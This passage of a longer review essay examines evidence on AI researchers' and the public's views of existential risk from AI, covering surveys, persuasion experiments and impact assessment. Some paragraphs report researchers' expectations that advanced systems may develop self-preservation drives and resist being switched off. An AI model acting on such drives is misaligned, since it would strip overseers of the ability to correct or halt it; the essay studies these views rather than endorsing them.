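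Wording has even larger effects on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. In 2023 AI Impacts gave some respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a year and asked for the probability. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2042 to 2098. This gap is puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it.

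Some critics suspect that people write "5 per cent" simply to mean "very unlikely". Ezra Karger and colleagues gave one group examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0 or 1 on a percentage scale, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. The reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if AI Impacts tested the "1 in X" format, with examples of rare events, on some of its own respondents.

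Grace included the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" because she cares about any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity, but as a result nobody can tell how much of the 10 per cent is literal extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that the share is low. Newspapers usually summarise the results as "risk of extinction", which she thinks can mislead.

### Who doesn't reply

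About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. If all of them thought extinction impossible, the 51 per cent of respondents who gave it at least a 10 per cent chance would be only about 4 per cent of everyone invited. A bias that large is implausible. If researchers who would give at least 10 per cent were twice as likely to reply as the rest, their true share of the field would be about 34 per cent rather than 51.

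AI Impacts has done more to address this problem than most groups that survey AI researchers. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. It paid people to take part, which should attract some people without strong feelings. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few quit when asked about extinction. Women were less likely to reply and gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of risk.

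For the most useful check, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate in 2023 was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction, so this is good evidence that worried people did not produce the result. But a good part of the headline figure therefore comes from people who, by their own account, had hardly thought about the question. The survey shows that AI researchers do not dismiss the danger, but not that they have examined it and found it real.

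Surveys that recruit from conferences also miss people. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to, and their researchers are probably underrepresented, according to the latest AI Impacts report. This could push the estimates down. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical that AI would suddenly start improving itself at an explosive rate. Company researchers may know more about what is coming, or they may have joined because they already expected it.

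Samples of volunteers give far higher estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to an event about the danger at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent before it began, compared with 16.2 per cent for AI researchers in 2023. In a series of filmed interviews by the campaign group Palisade Research, one man who had worked at two leading AI companies likened humanity's chances to a coin toss. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report by SMARTmania, says that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. The interviews are evidence that some insiders sincerely hold such views, but they don't show how common the views are.

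The 2024 survey also predates the AI break-ins of July 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers that October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred slower progress and 34 per cent faster. The difference between 34 and nearly 40 per cent could easily be chance, since a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about nine points, and the questions also differed.

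### Support for safety research

Researchers agree more about studying safety than about the size of the danger. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers for a survey, and 524 responded. They found that 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in the 2016 survey. They reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and presented them in 2022 at IJCAI, a large AI conference.

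Part of that rise may come from a new definition of safety. After consulting safety researchers, Zhang and colleagues described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who only wanted safer self-driving cars could have supported safety research without thinking about extinction. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues also altered many other questions, which limits comparison with its own series. Zhang's respondents rated "value alignment", the item on the list closest to the concerns of existential-risk researchers, as less important than the American public did. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more safety research, so support has at least not fallen.

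Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what separates worried researchers from the rest. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one large conference, and 111 replied. They tended to hold one of two sets of beliefs. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and thought others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation.

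In this sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". The figures total 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements if the same people answered both. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can take a danger seriously and still think that campaigners exaggerate it, so agreeing that the field should be concerned commits a researcher to little.

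Many respondents did not know the basic ideas of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) or knew only its name. Sixty-three per cent knew as little about instrumental convergence, the usual name for Bostrom's point about resources and being switched off. Field's summary gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, which can't be right if 37 per cent knew at least a little about it. Some of this ignorance is ordinary specialisation, since about 40 per cent knew equally little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning textbooks.

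The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas. Field infers that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject than people who find the whole idea silly. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme, and they would produce some of the correlation on their own. Better evidence on whether explanations change minds would come from experiments and from the interviews in which researchers have tried to change them.

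### Who works with whom

Publication records, provided one can interpret them, are a better test of how far the field has accepted the subject than researchers' beliefs are. A researcher can believe that a danger is real without giving anything up, but working on it takes time that could have been spent on something else.

*Mind the Gap*, a study from December 2025, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. It compared two groups that both study harm from AI: "safety" researchers, its term for those who concentrate on very capable systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and "ethics" researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as social bias. The study mapped who had written papers together and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group.

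That figure is hard to interpret without the sizes of the groups. If they were equal and people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within a group. If one group had nine-tenths of the authors, the share would be 82 per cent. The study's other main result is more informative. Roughly 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups, and removing a small number of the people who connected them made the separation much sharper. Contact between safety and ethics therefore depends on a few people, and could shrink quickly if they changed jobs or lost interest.

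Co-authorship is weak evidence of acceptance. People write papers with their students, nearby colleagues and others on the same grant, and two people who disagree about extinction can still write a paper together on testing language models. A lack of co-authorship is even weaker evidence of rejection, because most pairs of scientists in any field have never written together, and they don't reject each other's work. An ethics researcher may find safety papers convincing but never meet anyone to work with.

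### Safety research that isn't about extinction

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed. They found a large body of work on practical problems with current systems, much of it on interpretability and on adversarial robustness, which means making a system hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. They argue that this work continues an older engineering tradition of making aircraft and power stations safe, and that equating AI safety with preventing extinction will put off researchers who would otherwise help.

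Their review usefully corrects anyone who counts papers on "AI safety" as support for the extinction warning. It may overcorrect slightly, because a review of journals and conferences will miss much of the work that people worried about extinction post on forums. A paper's topic also does not show why its author wrote it. Chris Olah and his colleagues study interpretability partly because they fear what advanced systems might do, but someone at a bank may use the same methods to explain why a program refused a loan, and the two papers could look much alike in a database.

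### What a citation shows

Jehn and colleagues sorted the documents in their review by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they share many references. If a paper on crop failure and another on nuclear war cite the same ten studies of soot, the method puts them close together even if neither cites the other. The documents fell into ten groups. Some covered familiar dangers such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and others covered the field's philosophical foundations or neighbouring subjects such as economics.

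The spread of topics suggests that many disciplines have come across the subject, but a small group of people wrote many of the papers. The authors are concentrated in the United States and Britain. This could mean that universities elsewhere reject the subject, or it could mostly reflect where its donors and first institutes were.

A citation shows that an author thought a work worth mentioning, though not always for its merits. A critic who cites *Superintelligence* to argue against it still adds to its citation count. Other authors cite a famous book in their first paragraph out of custom, or cite their own work. Learning whether a field agrees with a work requires reading the sentences around the citations and sorting them by whether they express agreement, which few citation studies attempt on a large scale.

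Citations, like searches of official records, also miss conceptual influence. A student might choose her thesis topic because of a forum post and cite only the conference papers that followed. Citations in policy documents, which some universities use as evidence of impact, have the same problems.

### Forums, prizes and trust

Much of the AI safety community's work doesn't show up in citation counts. In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a qualitative study of how members of this community decide what to believe and whom to trust. They looked at web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might read a forum, get career advice from people he met through it, enter a competition,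 and take a job with a friend of one of the judges, all without needing approval from an ordinary academic department.

Forum users vote on posts, and on the most important sites, votes from well-regarded members count for more. Writers can therefore earn a reputation that matters greatly inside the community but not at all to most hiring panels. Prizes give donors influence over which questions people ask. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own estimates of the danger from AI. This was an unusually open invitation to critics, although the fund itself would judge whether they had succeeded. The fund closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

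Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe would also be true of particle physics, since every discipline has its own meetings, prizes and word of mouth about who is reliable. In AI safety, however, the same people are more often friends, funders and judges of one another's work. Such a community can grow for years without persuading anyone outside it, so its growth is poor evidence that AI researchers as a whole have accepted its ideas. But its members now work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where other people can test those ideas.

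### Endorsing a concern and working on it

In 2024 Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research between 2017 and 2022, though it was growing quickly. The estimate covers all kinds of safety, so the share concerned with extinction must be smaller. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent. If members of any other profession thought their work carried that risk, one would expect more than 2 per cent of their papers to be about preventing it.

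A researcher who sincerely believes in a 10 per cent risk may still not work on reducing it. She may not know what experiment would help, she may have a supervisor with other plans or no funding for the subject, or she may think that governments should deal with it. Similarly, most doctors believe that antibiotic resistance is dangerous, but very few of them do research on it. Some researchers probably don't mean what they say about the risk, or at least have not thought about it for long. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, but answering a questionnaire doesn't commit them to doing so.

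Some researchers show the opposite mismatch, publishing on robustness but considering talk of extinction ridiculous. AI Impacts already has most of the data it would need to study both kinds. It found its respondents through their papers, so with their permission it could compare each person's estimate with what they published before and after giving it. If those who answered 25 per cent or more were no more likely than the others to take up safety research in the following years, their belief has had little effect on their choice of topic. If they were much more likely to, the surveys would be an early sign of where the field is going.

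## Experiments on persuasion and on answering objections

Surveys measure what people think about extinction risk at one moment. To learn what changes their minds, researchers have shown people headlines, essays, interviews or a public lecture, then asked for their opinions. Few of these studies included a comparison group, so the strength of their evidence varies a lot.

### Two reasons to anticipate objections

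Writers on extinction risk often answer objections before anyone raises them. They may do this to find mistakes in their own argument or to persuade readers, and each aim requires answering different objections.

A scientist who wants to know whether she is wrong about nuclear winter should look for the critic most likely to refute her. That critic may ask how much soot the rain would wash out of the air, and she may have to give up her conclusion. The biologists who took the mirror-life warning to immunologists were looking for mistakes in the same way. If she wants to persuade newspaper readers, few of whom have ever wondered about soot, she should answer the objections they actually have, including bad ones. If most of them think the danger ended with the Cold War, correcting them could win her many supporters, but it won't tell her whether her soot figures are right.

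Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) contains an early published list of objections and replies. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation, and he answered nine objections. One objection was that human minds must be superior because logicians had proved that any digital computer will fail to answer some questions. Turing accepted the proof but replied that nobody had shown people to be free of similar limits. He suggested that people who found thinking machines too dreadful to believe in needed consolation more than an argument. He took the objection from telepathy seriously because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Answering the objections did not prove his own view, and he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments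 of a positive nature to support my views".

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected far more objections, all of them to worrying about AI. They sort these by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which leaves no category for an objection that turns out to be right. They hope to reveal the critics' motives, though they say they can't in good faith judge whether any particular argument has a hidden motive.

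Some of Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's replies to sceptics are good. One sceptic compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. They reply that companies are already spending heavily to build such systems, so a fairer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Other replies miss the point. Some sceptics say that an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of events, and that humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't happen. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call this incorrect because AI already does harm, but a sceptic can accept that and still think the full chain unlikely. If it had six events, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all six would be about 12 per cent. Someone using the objection to look for mistakes would have tried to estimate the probability of each event.

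### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the field often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. A *Nature* editorial made this complaint in June 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noticed that it appeared mostly in newspapers, blogs and social media, so they rewrote it as a formal argument. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

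They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. The executives signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside academics and others who did not share their financial interests.

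One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. More importantly, the formal version makes the complaint depend on effects that a critic doesn't need to assume. If a parliamentary committee spends eight of its ten AI hearings on superintelligence, it has less time for biased algorithms, whatever happens to investment.

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped to found CSER, answered *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. Price thinks *Nature* made a similar mistake by dismissing the fears of leading AI scientists without comparable expertise on the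 other side.

Price considers two objections to the principle. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that risk managers often have to use experts' rough judgements. The second objection is that anyone could block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on those estimates, and many of the AI researchers who supplied them had hardly thought about the question.

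A critic could agree that neither near nor distant dangers should be ignored and still object to how much attention extinction gets. Price wants researchers to study them together, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it. A regulator who can afford only one more employee must still choose between someone to check welfare algorithms and someone to test future models.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines in the style of the *New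 York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower ratings for present harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The second experiment did suggest some distraction, as the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be chance. Judging from their figures, the real effect in that experiment was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of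 0.4, so a big drop in concern is unlikely.

These results make it hard to argue that readers stop caring about biased algorithms once they hear about extinction. But participants can rate every danger highly, while a committee has to divide a limited number of hearings among them. A critic could therefore accept all three experiments and still worry that extinction takes legislators' time or research money away from other dangers. Answering that critic would require finding out what legislators and funders dropped when they took up extinction.

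### One-sided and two-sided messages

For decades, experimenters have studied the value of answering objections, mostly with messages about health, products and politics. One-sided messages ignore opposing arguments, two-sided messages mention them, and refutational two-sided messages also answer them.

In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of these experiments. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that messages that raised objections and answered them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages across 42 studies, with a correlation of 0.08. Messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages across 65 studies, with a correlation of -0.05. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54 per cent of those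 who read the message answering objections were persuaded, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the one-sided message.

The advantage isn't reliable either. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. Across the 107 studies of two-sided messages, the average effect was almost exactly zero. That average obscures the difference O'Keefe found earlier, because it combines messages that answer objections with messages that only mention them, and the two effects cancel out. More importantly, the result of a new study would probably fall between -0.28 and 0.27, so a writer who adds the other side's arguments could do noticeably better or noticeably worse than one who leaves them out. Specifying the audience or the type of message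 rarely helped, since the range still included both positive and negative effects in 90 of the 93 cases where O'Keefe and Hoeken did so.

A small poll about AI produced a result much like O'Keefe's. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, asked members of the American public for the probability that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar. It then showed each person an argument and asked again. In the first round, the page listed counterarguments under each argument without answering them, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20 per cent raised their estimates and 15 per cent lowered them.

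AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy. The people who saw counterarguments took part in a different round from those who didn't, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the results. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. This would be worth testing with randomly assigned groups, to show whether the counterarguments convinced people or they were just reacting to seeing them unanswered.

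### Protecting a belief from later attack

Answering objections may be more useful for keeping supporters than for winning them. In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people resist persuasion better if they first meet a weak form of the opposing argument, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this with widely accepted medical advice, such as brushing one's teeth after every meal. Students who read no attack on the advice rated their agreement at 12.6 out of 15 on average, and those who read an attack without any preparation rated it at 6.6. The average was 7.4 among students who read supporting arguments before the attack, and 10.3 among those who first read counterarguments and their refutations, which prevented about 60 per cent of the drop.

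McGuire (1961) suggested that people who never hear a belief criticised become overconfident in it. They see no reason to pay attention to arguments for it, which seem obvious, and they have no answer ready when someone criticises it.

Later studies found weaker effects. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests in 2010. On average, a person who had received this treatment resisted an attack better than about two-thirds of people who had received none, and better than about 59 per cent of those who had read only supporting arguments. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tried the treatment on climate change. Telling Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree about human-caused warming raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. A misleading petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed cancelled the whole gain. Participants who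 first read a detailed warning about the petition kept about two-thirds of the gain.

Researchers who warn of extinction often face organised opponents, as Sagan did, so they have reason to prepare their audiences for objections. But McGuire's students were defending beliefs they had held since childhood, whereas most people have heard little about extinction risk. His method also works whether or not a belief is sound. One of the beliefs he used was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend. If newcomers to a field learn a ready answer to every criticism, they may become harder to correct when the field is wrong.

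### Trying to persuade machine-learning researchers

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 machine-learning researchers several introductions to the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, followed by a talk by Gates and a piece by the language-model researcher Sam Bowman. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came last. Participants disliked philosophical approaches and any emphasis on fear or existential risk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence.

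The pilot measured which texts people liked, and people can like a text because it avoids the claim they dispute. Steinhardt's posts barely discussed the problem of giving AI the right goals and made no explicit claim about existential risk. The ratings therefore can't show whether the researchers preferred his way of arguing for the danger or preferred not to read about it. Gates and Burns could have tested this by asking participants to estimate the danger before and after reading each text. They could also have put different authors' names on the same text, since some complaints about "speculative" writing may have been reactions to who wrote it.

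Gates had also interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022, 92 of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked them what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and of the argument that such systems will resist being switched off. Opinion was split on both. Some thought that engineers would test systems and fix the problems before release, or that ordinary progress in AI would solve them. Others pointed out that humans don't have perfectly reliable goals either.

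Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to say yes.

These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. A "lasting effect" could be a better understanding of the argument or a firmer conviction that it is wrong. After a friendly conversation, people may want to tell the interviewer it was worthwhile. They may also credit the interview with a change that had another cause. AI was advancing quickly that year (OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April, soon after the interviews ended), and some of the researchers might have become more worried without speaking to Gates.

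A control group would deal with most of these problems. Gates could have interviewed a random half of the willing researchers about AI and the rest about an unrelated subject such as peer review, then later asked everyone the same questions about AI. Outside events would then have affected both groups. The most interesting result is that 15 per cent reported a new action, because one could check some of those actions in publications or grant applications.

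Discussion seems to change fewer minds when people already know the arguments. In a later project, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together to find out why. The worried group, all of them specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics, mostly experienced forecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups identified questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about 5 per cent. If the participants are right, even good answers to the other side's objections will resolve little of the disagreement before 2030.

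### A public lecture at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The event was therefore close to a refutational two-sided message, with the author answering the objections in person.

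Kestin and Soares reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered questions both before and after it. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents gave the same answer both times, and of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised their estimate.

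Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience's confidence in its answers also rose, mostly among newcomers. This fits the idea that arguments affect people most when the arguments are new to them, but two experts changing their minds could easily be chance.

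People who attend a weekday evening talk on extinction risk from AI are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93 per cent of attendees already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a poll that July. They also answered the second survey right after the talk, and the speaker plainly hoped for high numbers. Anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but didn't remove it. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so the study shows that the event changed some attendees' views that evening but not whether the change lasted.

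### Mayors, cities and development officials

Better experiments exist on how officials respond to research, although none concerns extinction. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the findings of studies of public programmes, valued large-sample studies more than small ones, and changed their estimates after learning the findings. In another, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. This is unusually strong evidence that research can change policy, because the researchers had a proper control group and checked what the municipalities did afterwards.

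Governments don't always act even on their own research. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities adopted the changes in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the results made little difference. They adopted 67 per cent of the changes to letters or messages they already sent, but only 12 per cent of those that required a new kind of message. The trials weren't randomly assigned to use existing or new messages, so cities may also have cared more about the messages they already sent. But the gap is large, and inertia is a plausible explanation, since someone has to remember to send a new letter every year.

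Eva Vivalt, who later became GPI's director, and Aidan Coville studied how policymakers, development workers and researchers react to new evidence about aid programmes. They found that people changed their estimates more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. People also paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, treating a rough estimate much like a precise one.

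The mayors in Hjort's study learned about a cheap policy already tried elsewhere, and they could check whether it worked by counting tax payments. The closest equivalent in existential-risk policy would be a checkable measure such as screening DNA orders. Officials who prefer evidence from large samples will have trouble with extinction risk, because there are no past cases of human extinction to study. The results also measure the effect of learning about a finding for the first time, and telling a minister about superintelligence for the fifth time may have no effect.

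The evidence from American cities suggests that researchers should try to change something the government already does. Adding a worst-case eruption to a risk register that civil servants already revise should be easier than persuading them to set up a new office. This would help explain why the British government accepted a biosecurity council modelled on an existing one but never created the independent institute that *Future Proof* proposed. However, amending the register may change nothing if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

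Vivalt and Coville's results may not apply directly to warnings of catastrophe. Officials might discount such warnings because they are bad news, but the study's participants were judging programmes, not dangers. The neglect of uncertainty seems more likely to carry over. If officials treat a guess as a measurement, a researcher who tells them that a catastrophe has a one-in-six chance may have more influence than her evidence justifies. She can reduce the problem by giving a range and explaining what would change it, though officials may remember only the midpoint.

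### Choosing claims because they persuade

An organisation that can measure what persuades people will be tempted to choose its claims by how well they persuade. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, found extinction the weakest theme, and advised campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious had groups of liberals and conservatives react moment by moment to messages about AI. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends that campaigners start with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face break-in, and only afterwards turn to future catastrophes.

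All of these claims may be true, and campaigners can reasonably begin with whatever their listeners care about. But someone who supports regulation because of what chatbots do to children has not agreed that AI might cause extinction. If Congress passes a good child-safety law, that person may think the problem is solved. A campaign can therefore build a large coalition that breaks up before winning the measures the organisers wanted most.

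Testing can also favour claims with little evidence behind them. AI Impacts included a dummy argument in its poll that said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, but was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, so a campaigner who kept the top three would have kept one that had nothing to do with danger. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often use, did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. It mentioned a 5 per cent chance of extinction, which may have reassured the half of participants whose initial estimates were 11 per cent or more.

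Message testing can do damage even if nobody lies. Suppose an organisation writes twenty accurate messages and tests them every year, each time replacing the least popular with variations on the most popular. Simple, confident versions will probably do better than hedged ones, so after a few years the qualifications will have disappeared without anyone deciding to exaggerate.

Persuasion research gives some reason to hope that good arguments persuade careful audiences. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* reports that strong arguments have a bigger advantage over weak ones when people think hard about the message. It also reports that stating a conclusion clearly, naming one's sources and spelling out the reasoning tend to help slightly. But people who take a quick online survey are not thinking hard, so a message that does well with them may fail with a specialist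 or a sceptical official.

The readers who discussed Gates and Burns's pilot disagreed about this danger. One suggested getting researchers to think first about related topics they already found reasonable, so that they might later reach the conclusion about extinction themselves. Another was alarmed and said that people who believe in the risk should choose arguments because they are true rather than persuasive. The first replied that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that drawing attention to a topic leaves people free to reject the conclusion. He has a point, but people can judge a conclusion more easily if they know that someone is leading them towards it.

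It would be safer for independent specialists, including sceptics, to grade the evidence for each claim before anyone tests it on the public. The organisation could then discard poorly supported claims and use audience tests only to choose the wording of the rest. If it published both the evidence grades and the audience scores, outsiders could see whether its most popular messages had the weakest evidence.

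## How universities, funders and researchers assess impact

The researchers in Brazil could measure how a study affected policy because they chose at random which mayors heard about it. Universities and donors can rarely do this, because they usually have a single book, institute or grant to judge and must estimate what would have happened without it. British universities publish such judgements every few years to win public money. Donors have less reason to publish theirs, but some have, and a few outsiders have checked the results.

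### Impact case studies

In the Research Excellence Framework (REF), expert panels grade the research of British universities, and public funding bodies use the grades to allocate money. REF's *Results and submissions* shows that effects outside academia made up a quarter of each subject's overall grade in 2021. Universities claim these effects in impact case studies of up to five pages, and larger departments must submit more case studies. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy submitted the equivalent of 98.05 full-time staff, so it had to submit eight.

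Under the rules for 2021, as compiled in Sheffield Hallam University's *Guidance documents for impact case studies* (2019), the research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", meaning that without it the impact would not have happened or would have been significantly smaller. The university must explain how the research had this effect, cite up to six pieces of research of internationally recognised quality, and list up to ten outside sources that could confirm its claims. Witnesses should normally state facts rather than opinions, and the university should say whether they took part in the events they describe.

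Panels give each case up to four stars for "reach" and "significance" together. Reach is how much of the relevant audience the research affected, and significance is how much difference it made to them. Under the rules, attendance figures can help to show reach but not significance.

The checks on impact case studies are weaker than the rules for writing them. Panel members judge each case from the document alone, without following its links, and outside sources are used only for audits. Panel members may therefore notice a gap in the university's account, but they could easily miss an alternative explanation that it left out. Universities also choose their strongest examples, and the template has no section for failed attempts or harm, so the cases can show that research sometimes has influence but not how often.

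Existential-risk research fits this system poorly. The official definition of impact includes reducing a risk, but panels ignore any benefit expected after the assessment period, which was seven years for the 2021 exercise. If a government adopts a rule that prevents a pandemic in 2045, the university can claim credit only for the rule. In *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies* (2023), Stevenson, Grant and colleagues examined more than 6,000 cases and found an average of about ten years between the start of the research and the end of the impact. They thought a balanced set of metrics would be hard to design because the routes to impact varied so much. About a third of the cases mentioned sums of money or a return on investment, but in too many different forms to add up.

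The next exercise is in 2029. Its rules keep the test of what would have happened without the research but drop the minimum standard of quality (REF, 2025). They accept impacts up to July 2028 and research by staff who have since left. Oxford could therefore claim credit for what the Future of Humanity Institute's research achieved after the university closed the institute.

### Oxford's 2021 case on AI

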